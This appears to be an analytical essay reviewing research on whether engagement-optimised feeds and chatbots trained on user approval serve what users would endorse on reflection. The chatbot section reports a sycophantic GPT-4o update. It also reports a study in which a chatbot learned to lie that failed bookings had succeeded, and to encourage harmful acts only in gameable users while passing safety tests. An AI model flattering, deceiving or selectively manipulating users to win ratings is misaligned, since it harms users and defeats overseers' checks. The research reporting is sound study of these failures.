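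Short trials can miss slow changes. If each outrage item in the two-state example hooked a user with probability 0.003 instead of 0.3, a trial of 50 outrage items would hook about 14% of users and one of 500 would hook 78%. Seven weeks or three months may be enough to change someone's view of a news story but not their party. Short trials can also overstate lasting change, because people may use a new feed more while it is new and go back to their old habits after the trial ends.

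Effects that spread between users are the hardest to measure. If the algorithm makes Nora angrier and she sends what she finds to a friend with a chronological feed, the friend changes too. The two groups become more alike, so comparing them underestimates the algorithm's effect. Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If a ranking sends a live-streamer more viewers from one group and she spends her evening answering them, viewers in the other group get less of her attention and may leave early. And if people write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, people with chronological feeds read those posts too, so comparing individual users can't detect the change. Researchers can capture more of these effects by assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same feed, but they then have far fewer independent units to compare and need a much larger study to detect an effect as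 small as the one on X.

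## Measuring the gap between what users do and what they endorse

An experiment that switched Nora's feed off and on could show how much viewing the feed induces in people like her, but not how much of that viewing they endorse. Measuring endorsement requires asking them or offering them a choice about their future viewing, and the result depends heavily on the method. Nora might give a clip four stars at one in the morning, regret the whole night's viewing at breakfast, say on Sunday that half an hour is her ideal, and refuse to pay for an app that would hold her to it.

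### Rating each item

The most direct method is to ask people about each item right after they see it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked mainly by predicted engagement, would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. People could answer yes, no or indifferent.

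People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. So the ranking increased use while barely improving what people said they wanted to see, and for political tweets it made that worse.

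These differences are small, and not all of them come from weak will. Someone may reply to a tweet they dislike because they think a false claim needs an answer. Others click to steer their feeds, as Li and colleagues found on Douyin and *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) confirms.

An item rating comes closest to Frankfurt's 1971 standard, because it records the user's attitude during use or just after. Milli and colleagues' question is a little more reflective than a "like", since it concerns what people want to see in future and they answered it in a survey instead of while scrolling. But it doesn't measure how much they want to watch. Nora could truthfully answer yes for each of 300 clips and still not endorse having spent the night watching them.

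Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. In contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism by race and religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. Their study had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might be able to find civil opponents whom its users would welcome. Still, people can endorse a one-sided feed, and a measure of endorsement should count that as endorsement.

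In a more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about values instead of posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and compared their stated values with those expressed in their feeds, using a list of 19 values such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the posts. For each person they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 between their own values and those the algorithm favoured when it chose among those posts.

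The negative figure came mainly from Democrats (−0.23, against −0.04 for Republicans). In a replication, it was slightly positive for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but posts they replied to did not, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. This is plausible, but the behavioural data are thin, covering 961 actions by 149 people, of which only about 65 were replies.

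This approach seems promising because Watson's standard is about values, but Epstein and colleagues did not ask whether anyone endorsed the feed. A nurse who ranks caring first may want her feed to be about football, and someone who values tolerance may want to read about intolerance. A negative correlation is a good reason to ask people whether they endorse the feed, but it can't replace their answers.

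### Actually and ideally

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and were then recommended one of ten other articles. One group was recommended the article they were predicted to actually want most, another the article they were predicted to ideally want most, and a third an article chosen at random. The important comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two predicted articles were different. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. All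 the ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" models a story about a paternity scandal. Just after reading, people said they enjoyed the "actual" kind of article more but thought the "ideal" kind was a better use of their time. A rating taken at that point can therefore favour either kind, depending on whether it asks about enjoyment or use of time.

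The result supports the basic complaint against optimising for engagement, since the recommendations that got more clicks left people feeling worse served. But Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal ratings, so gaps are probably smaller in an ordinary feed. Participants also didn't have to pay the monthly fee they named, and those who felt better off after reading about personal finance may not have saved any money.

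"Ideally" is also ambiguous. Like Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to crave a drug but not to take it, a person may wish that pensions interested him without wanting to spend this evening reading about them. Only wanting to spend the evening that way would count as endorsing the reading. A clearer question would mention the trade-off, for example by asking whether he would give up half an hour of something else to read the article.

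### Regret and the ideal amount

Questions about the amount of use avoid the problem of the 300 good clips. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked 1,933 American adults with Android phones whether they had used their phones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks. Those who answered "too much" or "too little" then said by what percentage they would ideally have changed their use. These questions ask people to look back, so they measure both regret and the ideal amount.

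Forty-two percent of participants said they had used their phones the right amount, and only 0.5% said too little. The rest, a little over half, said they had used their phones too much, and on average would have cut their use by 34%. Only 19% of all participants said their phones made their lives worse, so at least 38% thought they used their phones too much without thinking the phones harmed them overall.

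If people answer calmly, this comes close to Watson's standard. They are more likely to be calm in a survey on an ordinary day than just after the last clip, and three weeks is long enough to include good nights as well as bad ones. But the answer covers total time, so it doesn't identify which half hour a person regrets or whether they know what they would have done instead. It also doesn't identify a cause, since people can regret time on an app that merely happened to be available.

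### Accepting limits

People can state ideals without acting on them, so economists often prefer to see what people will do about them. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. A new limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app, and most people either had to wait up to 20 minutes to get more time or couldn't get any. Setting a limit was optional, but 89% set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks, after the final survey.

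The researchers concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day at the start. Access to limits cut this by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants spent about 12 of those minutes on other phone apps, where they had set fewer limits.

This measure fits Bratman's standard best, because a limit is a policy that a person adopts and keeps. It is also relevant to Dworkin's, because a person who keeps a limit can evidently act on her view of her own habits. Failing to keep one is harder to interpret. The limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but the actual cut was only 22 minutes, mainly because people asked for more time. Some were presumably giving in, and others may have had a good reason, as Nora would if her sister were in labour. So 22 and 53 minutes are best treated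 as rough lower and upper estimates of how much daily use this group wanted to be rid of.

After three weeks with the limits, participants chose between keeping them for another three weeks and taking various sums of money. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep them. About 58% would give up something, and 20% would give up more than $10. These choices are harder to dismiss than survey responses because real money could depend on them. But a low price is ambiguous, since it may come from someone who is happy with her evenings, can stop without help, is short of money, or doesn't realise she has a problem. The last group does exist, since people without limits or payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by an average of about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just told them their recent average.

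A second part of the experiment tested whether use is habit-forming. Some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less.

Habit matters because removing temptation today also reduces use later. In the simpler version of Allcott and colleagues' model, people carry a stock of habit from one three-week period to the next, and a share $\rho$ of it survives each time. The fading of the payment's effect gives

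$$\rho = \frac{12}{19} - \frac{19}{56} \approx 0.29.$$

An extra minute of use in one period adds 19/56, or about 0.34 minutes, to the next, 0.29 times as much to the one after, and so on. For someone whose use is steady, habit therefore accounts for $0.34/(1-0.29) \approx 0.48$ of each minute. If limits directly remove 22 minutes, the total long-run reduction $\Delta$ is those 22 minutes plus 0.48 of the reduction itself:

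$$\Delta = 22 + 0.48\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx 42 \text{ minutes a day}.$$

Allcott and colleagues' own estimate is higher, at 48 minutes or 31% of use, partly because they start from the first three weeks of limits, when the effect was somewhat larger. They attribute this use to self-control problems, meaning that it exceeds what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. Like Kleinberg's model, this definition gives people's advance plans authority over what they enjoy in the moment.

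The amount of unwanted use varies widely between people. In a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that these problems cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is less than 30 cents per unwanted hour at the average of 48 minutes a day. The loss, at least in money, can be small even when people spend far more time on something than they would choose, because the last minutes they spend on it are worth nearly as much to them as whatever else they would have done.

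The experiment ran in 2020, before short videos spread to most platforms, so the figures may be too low for an app like Nora's. But the surveys guided people in setting limits that matched their ideals, and the researchers expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

Schleef (2026) tests whether people will pay for a better algorithm, rather than for less of the same one. He elicited people's preferences, then had them choose among options with a recommender's help. They chose options worth more to them when the recommender served only their interests than when it was biased. The amount they were willing to pay for the better recommender varied widely. This is useful evidence that people will pay for recommendations that suit them, but they stated these preferences for the experiment and may not have examined them any more carefully than preferences about clips.

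### Wishing that nobody had it

People can also willingly use a product they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe this pattern in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, and at $39 if fewer other people on their campus were using it. On average, the same users would pay $24 to have TikTok shut down for everyone on campus, themselves included. When students who didn't use TikTok were counted too, the average rose to $43. Results for Instagram were similar.

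When the researchers asked students why they used something they wished no one had, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Some mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

None of the measures above would detect a user who endorses what she does but objects to the situation that makes it sensible. A student may open TikTok to keep up with her friends' jokes, stay exactly as long as she planned, and later think she was right to do it, given that her friends are there. She may still object to needing TikTok to keep up with them. Parents who drive their children to school because the roads are full of other parents driving are in a similar position. The student's complaint is serious, but it differs from the charge that a system gets people to do what they would not endorse. It could also arise on a platform with no personalisation.

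The average also does not show that most users want the shutdown. If a quarter of users would pay $150 for it and the rest would want $18 to accept it, users would still be willing to pay $24 on average.

### Judging with the facts

A fair test of Watson's standard would give people the facts about their feed and a chance to discuss them before they answer. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, likewise argues that observing behaviour is not enough without testing whether users endorse their decisions when they can reflect critically.

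None of the experiments described here did this in full. Allcott and colleagues came closest by telling participants how long they had recently spent on the apps before inviting them to set limits. But the researchers did not explain how the apps chose what to show or give participants anyone to argue with.

A fuller test would be simple to design. Researchers could show Nora a month of her own viewing, including the nights before shifts, explain automatic playback and ranking, and have someone argue both for and against the feed. She could discuss it with other users, then answer questions in private that day and again a week later. A randomly chosen second group would answer the same questions without the information or the discussion, to show what difference these made.

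Such a test would take hours per person, so samples would be small, and whoever selects the facts or a confident member of the group can influence the verdict. People may also be unable to explain their preferences, like the shoppers with the stockings, and *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) gives this as a reason not to rely on stated preferences alone. So the researchers should ask Nora for a verdict on her nights and not discount it if she explains it poorly.

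If the test itself creates Nora's view, it can't measure her actual approval, but it can still measure her hypothetical approval, which is the view she would form by reflecting. It would count against the test if her view depended on which researcher led the discussion.

### Ninety minutes a day

Even a good measure of endorsement doesn't show how much of the gap a personalised system has caused. In an invented example, Tom spends 90 minutes a day on a personalised feed. He would spend 60 on an unpersonalised feed that shows the newest posts first, and he endorses spending 45. The gap is 45 minutes (90 − 45). Personalisation causes 30 of them (90 − 60), and the other 15 would occur without it (60 − 45). Attributing all 45 to personalisation would overstate its effect by half.

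This calculation assumes that Tom endorses the same amount of time on both feeds. He may not. If personalisation finds him better posts, he may reasonably think that they deserve more of his evening, and if it finds him more arguments, less. With $A$ for his actual minutes on the personalised feed, $C$ for his minutes on the other, and $E_A$ and $E_C$ for the amounts he endorses on each, personalisation adds

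$$(A - E_A) - (C - E_C)$$

unendorsed minutes, as long as he spends at least as much time as he endorses on both feeds. Changing only what he endorses on the personalised feed changes the answer a great deal.

| Endorsed on the personalised feed | Endorsed on the other feed | Unendorsed minutes on the personalised feed | Of these, due to personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
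| 75 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |

His behaviour is the same in every row. In the third row, personalisation adds half an hour to his day and he approves of all of it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues draw much the same distinction between engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time, and addictive ones, which people choosing in advance would rather not have. They call for more research on how to tell the two apart.

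Averages can mislead even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose one user spends 90 minutes on the personalised feed, would spend 30 on the other, and would endorse spending 90 on either. A second user spends 90 minutes on whichever feed he has and endorses none of it. On average, they spend 90 minutes on the personalised feed, would spend 60 on the other, and endorse 45, exactly like Tom. But personalisation has caused no unendorsed use, because the first user endorses all the time it added and the second would have spent 90 minutes anyway.

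To avoid this mistake, researchers can randomly assign people to the two feeds, measure how far each person exceeds their own ideal (counting anyone at or below it as zero), and compare the average excess in the two groups. With many users like this pair, the average excess would be 45 minutes in both groups, so the difference would correctly be zero. This design also allows for people endorsing different amounts of time on different feeds.

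None of the experiments above combined these steps. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds but not the time people wanted to spend on them. Allcott and colleagues measured both actual and ideal use but did not change anyone's feed, and the six apps they studied include web browsers. Their 48-minute figure therefore corresponds to Tom's 45, not his 30, and a critic can't attribute it to personalisation without further evidence.

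### How measurement goes wrong

People may give answers that make them look good, and Khambatta and colleagues' training data contain a possible sign of this. On the "ideal" scale, the article with the highest average rating scored 65 out of 100, and the articles that the models picked for each individual scored 68. On the "actual" scale, the corresponding figures were 52 and 59. Tailoring therefore helped less with ideals, perhaps because people's ideals are more alike than their tastes. People may really share those ideals, or they may just agree on which answers sound respectable.

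Requiring people to act on their answers helps to separate the two. Telling a researcher that you use Facebook too much takes less effort than being locked out of it every evening for 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants kept renewing that commitment, and that those who used limits more also tended to report more trouble with self-control. Another check is to ask the same question about a product that should get a different answer. Bursztyn's (2025) trial registration for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* lists the same procedure for Instagram and for navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students who would also pay to abolish navigation apps would probably be expressing a general dislike of technology or misunderstanding the question.

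Guilt is harder to detect because a guilty person is sincere, but it should distinguish less between apps than judgement does. Someone who has merely absorbed the idea that screens are bad would tend to want less of everything on a phone. Allcott and colleagues' participants wanted 22% less Facebook on average, no change in email or maps, and slightly more music and podcasts. This looks more like judgement, although people may also have learned which apps to feel guilty about. For an individual, it helps to see whether the verdict changes when the facts do. If Nora learns that she slept eight hours after most of her late nights and had no shift the next day, but is just as disgusted with herself, her disgust probably isn't about sleep or her patients.

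Wording can change people's answers even when they are honest and feel no guilt. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that preferences vary with the framing and order of questions, and with whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In a well-known example from medicine, people like a treatment better if they hear how many patients survive instead of how many die. Allcott and colleagues' question about ideal use first mentions that some people say they use their phones too much, then that others are happy with their use. Reversing the order for half the participants would show whether it affects their answers. If a small change in wording moves the average ideal by 20 minutes, a finding that people exceed their ideal by 15 minutes is very weak evidence of a real gap.

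What people endorse can also depend on when they are asked. Kanwal and Tran note that hunger and arousal alter what people find desirable, and that people who plan to wait for something better often change their minds as the immediate reward gets close. Expectations also seem to matter. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some people learned three weeks ahead that they would be paid to use their phones less. They cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day during those weeks, but at the end they wanted a larger reduction than the control group did. The researchers suggest that these people had hoped to start cutting back early and were reporting their failure to do so.

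Repeated questions can show what kind of change this is. For a similar reason, Allcott and colleagues sent participants three text messages a week asking, for example, whether they had used their phones mindlessly in the past day. If Nora's Sunday answers agree with one another, and so do her midnight answers, but the two sets differ, she has a stable conflict, and the choice of standard decides which set counts. If her answers vary just as much from one Sunday to the next, she has no reason to accept their average as hers.

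## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Suppose Nora has a row with her ward manager and, at midnight, asks a chatbot to write him a message. The draft is sharp and makes her feel she is in the right. She gives it a thumbs-up, sends the message, and at breakfast wishes she hadn't. Her thumbs-up was explicit feedback, but she gave it in about a second, while angry and before she knew how her manager would react.

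People can sincerely approve of a chatbot's answer without having considered it, so their ratings may not be reflective, even though Greene and Shmueli call explicit feedback "reflective". A chatbot trained on ratings therefore may not serve what its users endorse much better than a video feed trained on watch time does.

### From a heart to a policy

Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta added the reactions of its own users. People could press and hold a reply from the Meta AI chatbot to give it a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of replies. Hearts and thumbs-up are both explicit signals, but the researchers chose hearts partly because they better predicted an implicit signal, whether new users would still be active in their second week.

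The next step was to train a reward model, which reads a conversation and estimates the probability $p$ that the user will give the latest reply a heart. For each recorded reply, $y$ is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, measured as

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Of the million examples, 900,000 had no heart, which the researchers recorded as a 0. Most of those users had probably just read the reply and moved on. Han and colleagues call the hearts "implicit" feedback, but the term fits the zeros better, because a user has to press and hold to give a heart.

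The chatbot then writes four answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the highest-scoring one. Even a slight preference in the reward model can quickly change the chatbot's answers. Suppose 1% of answers contain a farewell and the reward model always scores those higher. The highest-scoring of four answers then contains a farewell with probability $1-0.99^4$, or about 3.9%. If the chatbot learned to include farewells exactly as often as the highest-scoring answers do, this would rise to about 15% in the next round and 47% in the one after.

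Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, but far less often than that, because training also rewarded helpfulness and safety and penalised large departures from the original model. Han and colleagues tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
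| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Before training, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart, because people often give one as they end a chat. After training, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

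Some users presumably liked the cheerfulness, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the 28% rise in hearts was only 28 more per 100,000 replies, and the experiment didn't measure what everyone else thought. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

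The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

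User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A model that has learned to please the people rating it will tend to do well in a trial that counts their ratings, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

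OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the new reward. The episode is therefore good evidence that approval ratings can fail to detect sycophancy, but weaker evidence that they caused it.

### Targeting the users who reward it

OpenAI's update gave everyone the same model, but one model can treat people very differently, because it responds to what they reveal about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training on ratings could teach a chatbot to exploit this. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. It talked to simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. After each round, training made highly rated kinds of answer more likely and other kinds less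 likely.

In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. Thinking harder about the rating would not have helped these users much, because they didn't know the booking had failed.

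In another setting, which resembled therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and "gameable" users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without this cue. If 2% of users are gameable, someone checking 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them.

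Williams and colleagues tried several safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.
- They had a second model discard conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.
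- They ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which often showed no change after training. With 2% of users gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's.

Letting the chatbot reason before it answered almost never stopped the harmful advice either. Its written reasoning usually presented the advice as good for the user.

The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful answers, so the study can't show how many real people would. "Manipulation" fits the booking setting well but is slightly strong for the therapy setting, where the chatbot encouraged users to do what they already wanted. The experiment does establish that a developer can't dismiss the problem by pointing out that nearly all users give sensible ratings.

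### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar harms in real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They define values as principles that guide someone across many situations. The criteria for judgements and actions are therefore close to Watson's standard of endorsement. The criterion for beliefs goes beyond that standard, since someone can act entirely on her own values and still be wrong about the facts.

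Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the study mostly measured the risk of disempowerment, which it called *potential*. A user who regularly asks Claude whether she is a good person has moderate potential for distorted value judgements, whatever effect Claude's answers have on her. Patients also defer to their doctors, as Sharma and colleagues point out, and are often right to. The researchers called disempowerment *actualised* only if the conversation showed signs that it had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

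They used Claude itself to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a lenient test, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

| What is distorted | Severe potential | Signs that distortion happened |
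|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

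Some people expressed regret after sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. They came back saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (These phrases come from automated summaries designed to protect privacy, so they may not be anyone's exact words.) Most people who acted on false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, expressed no regret and kept believing. Their lack of regret does not count as endorsement by Watson's standard, which requires that a person not be deceiving herself.

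The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted, but much lower when there were signs that their actions or value judgements had been.

This looks like Nora's night, with approval first and regret later, but the study compared different conversations. No one rated the same conversation both at the time and later. The researchers also used expressions of regret to identify distorted actions, which they acknowledge helps explain the low ratings. People who choose to rate a conversation may also be unusual. The study gives good evidence that ratings don't reveal these risks, but it can't show how often people change their minds.

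It also can't show how much of this behaviour Claude caused. Anthropic stresses that users asked what to do or write, and that Claude complied. Some would otherwise have asked a friend, who might have given worse advice.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers per prompt did not much change the share of disempowering ones. Training with such a reward model may therefore be safer than training directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, but the reward model didn't correct the problem.

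### A month with a warmer chatbot

A user's early ratings of a chatbot can also be a poor guide to their later ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion and claims about a life of their own, and others colder and more formal.

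In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users would keep liking relationship-seeking behaviour. These versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. They increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points, with no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

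Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people want. Kirk and colleagues did not ask whether participants would reject the new desire on reflection, and someone may be glad to have discovered that she likes talking to a machine.

They also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and their wanting had risen or fallen. They found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, but random variation alone would put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

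Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference. Its manner seems to matter more, at least over a month of short chats. Participants noticed that it remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked it or on their health. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

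### Assistants that don't wait to be asked

Some assistants offer help unprompted and learn from how the user responds. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, an experimental assistant developed mainly at NVIDIA that watches a user's screen and decides when to make a suggestion. Coco's decision scores 1 if the user engages with the suggestion and 0 if the user rejects it.

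With these scores alone, Coco could avoid rejection by hardly ever making suggestions. So a language model also looks back for times when Coco stayed silent and the user later got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. It marks those silences as mistakes, and Coco learns from the corrected decisions. But the language model is instructed not to infer a preference from the user's silence alone.

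However, getting stuck is weak evidence of wanting help. A student who repeats a calculation may be practising, and someone struggling with a difficult paragraph may want to work it out herself. Shao and colleagues accept that such moments are only potential opportunities to help, and expect users' later reactions to correct the errors.

Ten people used Coco for a week. Its score for timing, which combines how many of its suggestions were welcome with how many needs it caught, rose from 0.199 to 0.515 (1 would be perfect). The score was based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, dismissed suggestions and requests for help. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise may be due to participants getting used to Coco. In a separate test with simulated users, the same method raised the rate of false alarms from about 5% to 25%, largely because the untrained assistant had rarely offered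 help.

While studying, one participant accepted Coco's offer to write quiz questions, and she kept using them. She would probably endorse that on reflection, since it helped her learn. But the timing score would rise just as much if she welcomed an offer to write all her first drafts and gradually lost the ability to write them herself. Shao and colleagues warn that this kind of learning may reinforce undesirable habits. Several participants wanted to see more of what Coco had learned about them.

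### Judging the rating by its conditions

Nora's thumbs-up is good evidence that the draft pleased her at midnight. A judge should ask what she knew when she gave it before treating it as evidence that she endorses sending the message. She hadn't seen her manager's reply, just as the users in the booking task hadn't seen the error. If the chatbot had exaggerated how badly her manager treated her, she was also judging the draft on false information.

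It also matters what she thought she was rating. She may have meant that the draft was well written, that it was nice to have someone on her side, or that she was finished and going to bed, which is apparently what many of Meta's users meant by a heart. A developer who records all three as a 1 can't tell them apart later by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

An implicit signal can be better evidence than a rating if the person gave it under better conditions. Suppose Nora saves the draft, rereads it on her day off, deletes the insults and sends the rest. She hasn't rated the draft, but her edits show which parts she endorsed once she had calmed down.

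## Whether influence without endorsement undermines autonomy

Suppose the evidence goes against Nora's feed. A randomised comparison shows that it adds half an hour to the nights of people like her. When researchers give her the facts and ask her on several calm days, she disowns that half hour every time. It still takes an argument to get from there to the conclusion that the feed undermines her autonomy:

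1. The system induces a behaviour.
2. The user would not endorse the behaviour on reflection.
3. People act autonomously only if they endorse what they do, or would endorse it on reflection.
4. So the system undermines the user's autonomy.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Nora might otherwise have spent the half hour on late-night television and disowned that too. In that case the feed has replaced one unendorsed half hour with another, and she governs herself no less than before. The argument also needs the claim that, without the system, she would have done something she endorses. This is easy to believe on nights before a shift, since she would have been asleep.

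### Data from behaviour that people don't notice

None of these premises concerns where the system's data come from. Greene and colleagues thought that learning from nonconscious behaviour may itself reduce autonomy. But if a physiotherapist notices a limp that her patient is unaware of and changes his exercises because of it, he loses no autonomy, because he came to get his knee mended.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) concludes that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that doesn't show what people endorse.

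But a system can take no account of what people endorse without working against it. A feed in random order would do the same, and would still show Nora plenty that she approves of. The argument also depends on the claim that people tend to disown what holds their attention. If so, a system that maximises attention will favour disowned content without anyone intending it. The evidence is mixed. Attention and endorsement clearly conflicted in Khambatta and colleagues' study of articles, but in Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter they conflicted in political posts but not overall.

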